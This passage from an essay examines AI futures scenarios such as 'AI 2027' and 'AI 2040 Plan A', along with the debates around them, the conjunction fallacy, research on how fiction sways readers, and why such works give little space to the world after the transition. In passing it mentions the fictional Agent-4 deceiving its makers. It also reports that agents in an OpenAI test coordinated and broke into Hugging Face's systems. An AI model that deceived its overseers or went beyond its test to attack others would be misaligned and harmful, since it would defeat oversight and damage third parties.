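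The supplement had anticipated some of this, warning that people who expect bargaining power to decide the outcome will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position. It suggested a waiting period before anyone could sell, though it called this somewhat paternalistic. It also proposed releasing a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium, and separately, reserving a tenth for people who have behaved altruistically. But it considered large-scale redistribution politically infeasible. The critic replied that a ban on selling would need no redistribution, and that the law already stops people from selling their organs or signing away most pension rights.

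Another reader doubted that many people would sell. A fair share is about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and there may not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of such shares. The Russian comparison is also weaker than it looks, because many Russians sold when they needed cash, while these sellers would already have the dividend. Yet someone with no interest in galaxies might happily swap one for a house on the beach, and beachfront land is among the few things the existing rich could offer.

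Readers also objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists or other fanatics, who might order their AIs to keep them faithful forever. A defender of the epilogue answered that the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values win, and that agreeing to tolerate each other had worked better than religious wars. Any such agreement needs enforcing over enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* builds on the supplement's suggestion to attach a condition to every probe sent to settle another star, and proposes putting superintelligent surveillance on board.

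When a reader pointed out how hard it would be even to define torture, one of the authors agreed that people should mostly leave such questions to the AIs, which might be wise enough to answer nearly all of them. The epilogue was an attempt to be more concrete. The author added that making AIs that wise might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. Leaving these questions to the AIs also doesn't settle who gets what. In Alexander's account, countries and companies will probably give their AIs their own values, and the AIs will then bargain with one another. An AI bargaining for a rich country starts with more to offer.

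### Who should own the AI companies?

AI 2040 expects the leading AI companies to strongly oppose the deal and to find reasons why it is bad for humanity. The scenario leaves out that fight because it assumes that America chooses well.

AI 2040 also leaves out the possibility that the government nationalises the AI companies. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this was the most likely outcome of an election about AI. The reader expected candidates to compete to offer the simplest and most drastic solution, and argued from the precedent of Prohibition that the country could nationalise a few unpopular companies.

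Even a government alarmed enough to sign the deal might not take over the AI companies, since governments leave many dangerous things, such as nuclear power stations, to private owners under close inspection. The team also has a reason to avoid a takeover, because Kokotajlo doesn't want a huge army of AI geniuses to answer to a few chief executives or to one president, and nationalisation would transfer control from the executives to the president. But the scenario could have included a takeover without recommending it, as it does with Plans B, C and D. Plan A depends on voters being frightened enough to support a treaty but not angry enough to demand a takeover, and a branch in which they do demand one would have tested that assumption.

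In *Plan A*, a follow-up post published the day after *AI 2040*, Larsen (2026) asked for competing scenarios of the same kind. He noted that nobody had publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth, so their difficulties remained hidden.

Ramez Naam objected instead that the plan already gives the government too much power. He argued that its controls on chips and research violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and restrict searches, and called it "a recipe for authoritarianism" despite its good intentions. Mowshowitz replied that free countries restricted people far more during the pandemic and often do so for worse reasons. At first, the inspectors would deal mainly with a few companies and their enormous buildings, but as training gets cheaper, they would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. Alexander concedes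 that stopping that trend entirely might take measures that look authoritarian, so Naam's objection gets stronger the longer the controls last.

### Stopping for longer

That also counts against Plan S, which would stop AI development for decades if possible, but Soares still prefers Plan S. He called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he expects it to fail as written. He hopes that attempting Plan A would produce enough alarming evidence to make leaders switch to a shutdown.

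The authors sympathise with Plan S, but say the choice depends on how long a deal would last and whether stronger AIs would help with safety. They think even a well-run Plan S might collapse into another race within about a decade. In the discussion afterwards, a reader proposed making the halt last by destroying chip factories, their equipment and many existing chips. A member of the team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. The drawback is that a hidden stock of, say, 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world that had stopped making them.

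Since publication, Kokotajlo has also changed his mind and now thinks America should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow too. If he is right, China's agreement, the least believable step in the plan, could come after American regulation, when China would have less reason to suspect a trick.

### Faster than the accelerationists

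People who want AI to go faster made the opposite complaint. Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made the models of 2026 safe. He wrote that alignment had improved along with ability, and that customers want products they can control. Larsen replied that Plan A isn't that sort of pause, since it scales AI quickly to the level of top experts and stops only there. Tabarrok pointed out that the plan's first recommendation is still to "buy time". The plan is slow only compared with the explosion its authors expect, so both descriptions are accurate.

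Alexander presents this as an advantage. If accelerationists want double-digit growth in the 2030s, he offers them triple-digit growth, along with a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050. The offer should appeal to anyone who shares the team's view of what AI can do, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting real restrictions in return for cures they don't expect to arrive.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought this was the real disagreement. He would oppose Plan A if he were sure AI was a normal technology and lean towards it if he were sure superintelligence was coming in 2030, but he is sure of neither. He suggested that the two sides agree now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep the promise, since people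 have crossed earlier red lines without much thought. The choice of trigger also matters, because in *AI 2027* most of the job losses come after superintelligence, when a slowdown would be too late.

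## What detailed scenarios do to readers' judgement

Buterin proposed his triggers for people who can't decide between two pictures of the future. A long, well-told scenario can persuade them for a bad reason, because each extra detail tends to make the story more believable even though it can only make it less probable.

The second part is the same arithmetic that counts against the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The chance of all ten happening is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If the writer adds an eleventh step that also has an 80% chance, the total falls below 9%. Adding an event can never raise the total, because the longer story comes true only if the shorter one does.

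A scenario's ending is more likely than any one route to it. If one route had a chance of about 11%, five others had 8% each, and only one of the six could come true, the ending would have a chance of about 51%. A critic who shows that the exact plot of *AI 2027* is improbable therefore hasn't shown that superintelligence by 2030 is improbable.

### An invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested whether people follow the rule that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. In July 1982, the two psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete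 suspension of relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although the second outcome includes the first.

Students made a similar mistake. On average, one group estimated a 2.2% probability of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, while another estimated a 3.1% probability of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood.

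Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people naturally ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the cause and effect together. Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by how likely they were. When the list included "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked the killing as more likely than the businessman being a drug addict. When the list said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. *AI 2027* gives causes and motives throughout, including Agent-4's reasons for deceiving its makers.

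A kinder interpretation of the Istanbul result is that an invasion may not have occurred to the first group, in which case the question gave the second group useful information. Scenarios can inform readers in the same way. Someone who had never considered that spies might steal an AI model should probably think an arms race more likely after reading about such a theft. But that reader should still think an arms race of any kind at least as likely as one that starts with a theft.

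### 158 per cent

Considering several scenarios instead of one can still distort judgement, though consultants sell such exercises as a cure for overconfidence. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tried them on experts, who imagined different futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

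The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and question their own, were the worst affected. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, adds that the inflation increased with detail and was greater for stories of change than for stories of continuity. This is a problem for stories about the transition to advanced AI, because they are about change.

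Suppose someone reads both endings of *AI 2027*, then Plan A, then the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau", and finds each about 40% likely. The total is 160%, before counting any future that nobody has written about. Scaling the four down equally to fit within 100% would leave each with at most 25%. The reader might never notice the problem without writing the numbers side by side.

### Fiction as evidence

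Yudkowsky applied the Istanbul result to predictions about technology in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. In another essay, from 2007, he warned against treating fiction as evidence, complaining that people who bring up *The Terminator* in an argument about AI talk as if the film were a case from history. A screenwriter chose the film's events, so they are no guide to how a real AI would behave. Even people who reject the film may start from it and adjust their view too little. He also pointed out that a story can't easily show probabilities, a difficulty the AI Futures Project later conceded.

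Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose the events in AI 2027 because they seemed likely, which partly answers the concern that stories favor exciting events. But the lies told by Agent-4, an AI in the scenario, are still no evidence that real AIs will lie. Evidence would have to come from the argument about training that led the team to write those lies, or from tests of real systems.

The team defends writing a detailed story on the grounds that other people can find its mistakes. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander hoped that *AI 2027* would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible, or at least get people talking specifics about why they disagree". The first hope is a little worrying after the Istanbul experiment, because detail can make a forecast feel plausible whether or not it is right. The second has worked out well, since titotal's corrections and the team's own grading both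 depended on details the team had published. Someone who predicts only that AI will transform society within a few years also relies on a chain of steps, but leaves them unstated, so nobody can check them.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to judge how probable it is. That seems reasonable, though it depends on readers looking for probabilities elsewhere. The people who read *AI 2027* in April 2025 saw a gripping story, and far fewer of them will have seen the corrections made to its model that December.

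### A month after the story

Overestimating a story's probability would matter less if the effect soon wore off. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, who teaches literature, and five colleagues tested this with climate fiction. Weber (2024) reports in *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?* that they divided more than 2,000 Americans into three groups. One group read a Paolo Bacigalupi story set in a future Southwest ravaged by climate change. Another read a Helen Simpson story in which two men discuss global warming on a plane while a fellow passenger has a heart attack. The third read a David Foster Wallace story without environmental themes.

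Right after reading, both climate groups were more worried than the third group and more likely to expect droughts, poverty and refugees. Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, an account by one of the researchers, calls the effects small to medium. A month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant, though some may have remained that were too small for the experiment to detect.

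The researchers expected novels to have longer-lasting effects than short stories. They also stressed the importance of hearing a message repeatedly from different sources, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*. *AI 2027* is longer than most short stories, and many of its readers have since heard about it again in podcasts and arguments. But the climate stories worked partly because readers felt absorbed and sometimes identified with the characters, and *AI 2027* has hardly any characters to identify with.

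Research on the effects of reading about AI is more limited. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and compared their answers before and after reading. The readers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed. The result on losing control of AI, the subject closest to *AI 2027*, was inconclusive. The researchers used articles rather than stories and did not question the readers again later.

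Experts may be harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI and randomly gave each one of four texts. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Responses to these two were similar, and none of the four texts shifted opinion significantly. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. One respondent dismissed the text they read as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

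A story can also feel close without changing the reader's mind. In the two studies in *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI to write episodes from their own possible futures. The AI supplied the scenario's structure and physical detail, and the participants added their feelings and point of view. The episodes made two long-term policy risks feel close but changed attitudes less reliably. One participant found a 14-month wait to see a specialist unrealistic. Others found the wait believable but did not believe that science funding had caused it. These participants objected to a particular step in the scenario, as Alexander hoped readers would.

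### Attention and decisions

Rodriguez and Cox put the readership of *AI 2027* in the millions, which is rare for a forecast with five research supplements. They and Axios both report that Vice President JD Vance read it, but neither report gives an example of a decision he made because of it.

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI". The hearing was mainly about a real incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

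In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a chance of about 50% that AI companies will automate their research by the end of 2028. He asked for far more openness, complaining that METR could investigate only one of several incidents and had just six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to reduce the share of their computing power used for AI research, perhaps from around half to 10%. Openness is also one of Plan A's principles, but Kokotajlo mentioned neither Plan A nor *AI 2027* in his five-minute talk. *AI 2027* probably helped make him an obvious witness, as did having worked at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence in it.

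Other proposals from the same weeks also match the scenarios' concerns. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that the United States will propose a system with China for warning about AI incidents. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) covers a bill that would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. The July break-in is a simpler explanation for these proposals than the influence of Kokotajlo's team. Better evidence of influence would be an official who names a scenario as a reason for changing course, or a draft policy that changed after its writers read one. The Citrini memo's influence is easier to trace because share prices showed what investors did the next day.

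### Does a story about a race encourage one?

Any influence *AI 2027* has had on governments may not have been in the direction its writers wanted. Some critics say its vivid race between America and China persuades readers that the race is unavoidable and that their own side had better win. China's theft of Agent-2 and America's dominance in the hopeful ending support that criticism. But racing leads to extinction in the other ending, and the team's next scenario was about a treaty.

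The race argument came up repeatedly at the Senate hearing. Senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," and Gary Peters worried about a competitive disadvantage. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own economy. None of the senators Liu quotes on the subject mentions a scenario, and they didn't need one to think of the race argument. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, over two years before *AI 2027* came out, and Vinge made the same argument about governments in 1993.

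The experiments make the charge believable. If mentioning an invasion of Poland can raise professional forecasters' estimates, a story with three years of thefts and threats could make a race seem more certain than it is. Plan A could have the opposite effect. It gives a treaty a 5–20% chance, but its descriptions of chip inspectors and data centres in Mongolia may make one seem likelier.

A researcher could test the critics' charge fairly cheaply. One group would read *AI 2027* as published, a second would read a version in which OpenBrain's closest rival is another American company, and a third would read something unrelated. All three would be asked whether America should slow down, once right after reading and again a month later. If the first group was the least in favour of slowing down both times, the critics would have a good case.

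## Why the world after the transition gets so few pages

People in such an experiment would learn a lot about the race and very little about the world it leads to, whichever version of *AI 2027* they read. Critics make the same complaint about transition stories in general, and a rough count can test it.

In this count, the transition ends when the world reaches a condition that lasts for the rest of the work. Any passage about that condition counts as being about the world after the transition, even if a character describes it before it arrives. The strict figures include only passages that clearly meet this rule, and the generous figures add the doubtful cases.

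| Work | What the strict figure includes | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Manna* | Life in Australia, without its founding | 55% | 60% |
| *Accelerando* | "Survivor" | 11% | 39% |
| *The Ministry for the Future* | Nothing | 0% | 21% |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | The paragraph on 2035 | under 3% | perhaps 10% |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The closing scene | about 1% | perhaps 5% |
| *AI 2040*, main text | Nothing | 0% | about 35% |

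The works are measured in different units, so a gap of a few points between them means nothing. The figures for *Manna* are based on page counts from an early edition, and would be higher if the American dormitories counted as a second end state. The figures for *Accelerando* are based on the contents page of a free edition, on the assumption that the last story is as long as the average of the other eight. The higher figure for *Accelerando* includes the refugees on Saturn, although their situation is temporary because they are still arguing about whether to flee.

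Robinson doesn't believe in any lasting condition. His generous figure counts the 22 chapters after chapter 84, where the carbon coin seems to be working. The figures for *AI 2027* are rough word counts of the story up to each ending. For the race ending, the generous figure also includes 2028 to 2030, when people live comfortably without knowing they have lost control.

*AI 2040* is the hardest case because it includes a pause that starts around 2035. If each year gets equal space, the pause fills about 35% of the text. But the plan is to end the pause as soon as researchers have solved alignment, so it is still part of the transition. A strict count of the text about the world afterward is therefore zero, excluding the epilogue. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* puts the scenario's length at 90 pages, so even a nine-page epilogue would raise the strict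 figure only to about a tenth.

The complaint is therefore fair for the two scenarios but not for *Manna*, and it is debatable for *Accelerando*. Brain and Stross wrote in the early 2000s and knew much less about how AI would develop than Kokotajlo's team did, but they gave more space to the world after the transition.

### Nobody can see that far

*AI 2027* fits poorly with the most common explanation, Vinge's claim that people can't foresee what lies beyond the singularity. If ignorance were the reason, the scenario should stop where people's knowledge does. Instead it continues well past that point, describing what one superintelligence secretly offers another in July 2028, which is surely harder to guess than how people without jobs would spend a week.

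The AI Futures Project's website for *AI 2040* has three supplements under the heading "Speculative Analysis", covering the government of space, AI forecasters that advise voters, and how to align a superintelligence. The main story depends on the forecasters and the alignment work and includes both, but it leaves out the plan for space. Since all three topics are speculative, something other than uncertainty must explain the omission.

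### Where the method stops

For *AI 2027*, a better explanation is how the team wrote it. They wrote one period at a time and had less to build on with each step, so it makes sense that the last five years get a single paragraph.

This explanation doesn't work for the other books. Stross published his nine stories in order between 2001 and 2004, and the last three probably make up the longest part of the novel. Robinson started from the outcome he wanted and worked backwards, so he should have had the most to tell about it, yet he scores zero. The *AI 2040* team did write about the world after superintelligence, but didn't put it in the main text.

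### The man with toothache

George Orwell argued in "Can Socialists Be Happy?" (*Tribune*, Christmas 1943, published under the name John Freeman) that writers can make happiness convincing only as a relief from something worse. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* enjoy their dinner because Christmas comes once a year and they are poor for the rest of it. He thought descriptions of permanent happiness were dull, including H. G. Wells's clean and sensible utopias and the usual picture of heaven. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache, who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

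The last chapter of Marshall Brain's *Manna* runs to about 2,900 words, and almost nothing goes wrong in it. Brain mostly describes what has disappeared, including advertising, profit and envy. His best image compares the newcomers to zoo animals released into the wild, and it works because the reader remembers the dormitory where Jacob used to live. By the end Jacob is growing flowers outside his bedroom window and calls his life perfect, so the story has nothing left for him to do.

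Orwell explains why the chapter about life after the transition is dull, but Brain still gives Australia more than half his book. Stross fits the theory better, since he keeps the last third of his novel lively by making his survivors poor and frightened and keeping the family quarrelling. The race ending of *AI 2027* doesn't fit at all, because its final world gets only a paragraph even though it contains no happy people to make it dull.

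### Whose idea of good?

A writer who describes a good world also has to decide what is good, and people disagree about that. One way to avoid this is to have the AIs decide. When the slowdown ending finishes, AIs are still working out which values to take to the stars. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, the superintelligences first solve whichever philosophical problems have solutions and then help governments plan the rest.

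Readers pressed the team on this in the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*. One asked why nobody was talking about *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that, roughly, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Another participant liked the idea but had assumed that anything in Plan A should fit into a paragraph that a fairly smart person would find fair, and he had no such paragraph for this idea.

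One difficulty is that someone who has thought for a thousand years may want things that their earlier self would find alien. The participant proposed imagining many such future selves, asking what each would do if it were trying to help the present one, and acting only where they agree. That may be a sensible instruction for an AI, but it doesn't describe a future that a novelist or a minister could picture.

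Disagreement about values explains some of why writers say so little about the world after the transition, but it excuses less of the omission than it seems to, as Brain's *Manna* shows. Half of his Australians live in virtual worlds and Jacob lives in an imitation of the eighteenth century, and Brain describes both without deciding who is right. But he has to decide who owns the robots and who may disconnect a citizen's muscles. A writer can answer such questions before philosophers agree on the good life, and voters would want those answers more than a theory of the good life.

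### Warnings and nervous readers

Writers who mainly want to warn people may feel that they have finished once the disaster is clear. That fits the race ending, where describing the data centres at greater length wouldn't frighten readers more. *Manna* continues past the dormitories because Brain also had a remedy to propose and needed to show it working. If this explanation is right, recommendations should describe the end state at greater length than warnings do. *AI 2040* doesn't fit, because it is a recommendation and its main text describes no end state.

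The remaining explanation is fear of losing readers, which is the reason Alexander gave for keeping the galaxies out of the main text of *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo is willing to recommend a treaty to people who probably won't listen, but he might still not want to lose support for it by discussing an auction of galaxies.

The precaution didn't work on everyone. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought that much of the piece was too "out there" for politicians, and that they neither know nor care what an *acausal trade* is. An acausal trade is a bargain between parties who can't communicate but can predict what the other would do. Readers who dislike strange ideas will probably be put off by earlier parts of the piece, before they reach the epilogue.

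No explanation covers every row of the table. The method of writing best explains *AI 2027*, and worry about readers best explains *AI 2040*. Robinson's zero is a matter of principle, which the work of the literary critic Fredric Jameson helps explain. Robinson studied with Jameson and dedicated *The Ministry for the Future* to him. In *Archaeologies of the Future* (2005), Jameson argued that utopian writing counters the belief that no other system is possible by making readers think about "the break itself", more than by picturing life afterwards. On that view, a novel can be entirely about the transition and still be complete. The argument is less useful for a policy proposal, which is meant to persuade people to choose one particular break over several others.

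### Two books without a route

At least two people have filled a book with the future after the transition, so it is not impossible to describe. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy, an "em", on a computer. It describes the resulting society subject by subject, from cooling systems to romance, and discusses the transition only near the end.

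Hanson gets his details by applying ordinary science to that one assumption. Anyone can copy an em, so whenever wages rise above the cost of running another em, somebody makes another, and wages fall back to about that cost. Most ems therefore earn barely enough to exist. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person. To feel natural, its robot body has to respond a thousand times faster too, so it must be about a thousand times shorter, or roughly two millimetres tall. The era lasts only a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em experiences as one or two thousand years.

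The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is less concrete about institutions and more concrete about daily life. Bostrom, who had already written a well-known book on the dangers of getting to superintelligence, here supposes that everything has gone well and asks, through a week of lectures by a fictional version of himself, what people would have left to do. They would lose more than their jobs. Nobody would need to exercise to stay healthy if a pill worked better, and a parent might have to accept that a machine is better with the children. Bostrom spends hundreds of pages on whether such a life could still have a purpose, and very few on how anyone would reach it.

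Neither book shows that its author can predict the future. Hanson expected brain emulations to be the first machines able to replace human workers generally, but so far language models have come much further than emulations. His emulations are also copies of people, so their behaviour is far easier to work out than a superintelligence's. He expects something stranger to follow them, so even his world might not count as an end state under the strict rule.

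The two books show that a writer can describe a world without claiming to know that it will arrive. Hanson and Bostrom each fix an assumption and work out what follows. *AI 2040* does the same when it stipulates that America chooses wisely. At least in a work that already rests on stipulations, ignorance of the future is a poor reason to leave out an end state, though it is a good reason to give that end state a low probability.

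### What the blank costs

A description of the world after the transition matters more for some choices than for others. Someone comparing Plan A with an open race hardly needs one, because nearly any world with people in it is better than extinction. It matters more when comparing Plan A with Plan S, which would stop AI development for decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A gives an 85% chance of a good outcome and Plan S gives 90% but takes thirty years longer. About 60 million people die each year, so 1.8 billion would die during the extra wait. Many of them might have lived if the world after Plan A had cured ageing, but waiting would do much less harm if that world were only a richer version of the present. A reader can't weigh the extra five percentage points against the thirty-year delay without some idea of what those years would be like under Plan A.

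Describing the world after the transition only briefly also gives readers less to object to. *AI 2027* covers the world government under American control in about a sentence of its hopeful ending, and readers could easily finish the story relieved without noticing it. The epilogue to *AI 2040* is specific enough to dispute, which is why its permanent inequality drew a reply, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*.

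The reply proposed handing out only the nearest 1,000 light years at first and awarding each further shell of space later, through a new contest or civic process. A commenter noticed that people could clone themselves to win a larger share, and the author suggested counting all of a person's clones as one claimant. Because the proposal was definite, two strangers could find and fix a flaw in it within a few paragraphs, though they didn't settle how to divide the universe. Larsen's case for working policies through in detail should apply equally to the world those policies are meant to produce.

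Detail can also do harm. The reply warned that policymakers might come to see whatever the epilogue called tolerable as normal. Arguments lose their qualifications as people repeat them, so "a permanent underclass is fine as long as everyone is rich" could become "a permanent underclass is fine".

### "Detailed prophecy is not our business"

Some people think writers are right to say little about the world after the transition. *On owning galaxies* calls the debate over who gets which galaxy a failure of imagination. It argues that property rights are a peculiar human custom, and that a superintelligence would have to want very particular things for the custom, or humans, to survive. If that is right, time spent on how to divide the galaxies is time taken from keeping people alive. Orwell similarly advised socialists to name the direction in which humanity should move and go no further, because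 "detailed prophecy is not our business".

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* is more practical. To avoid forcing civilisation onto one course too early, it recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new world institutions explicitly temporary, so that better-informed people, perhaps helped by trustworthy AIs, could decide later.

That is good advice about galaxies, but keeping a decision open takes work in advance. The same essay also recommends that people start working out what rights AIs should have and how to make better decisions about space. Some steps in the transition can't be undone. A reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* pointed out that once companies have published all their research, nobody can make it secret again, and argued for plans that people can amend later. To know which steps to be careful about, a planner needs at least a rough list of the worlds worth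 keeping possible.

Waiting can also make agreement harder. Two countries may agree to split something equally while neither knows which will be stronger, but an equal split looks worse to the stronger country once both know. In Plan A, the two governments start negotiating in 2029, when both already know that China is behind.
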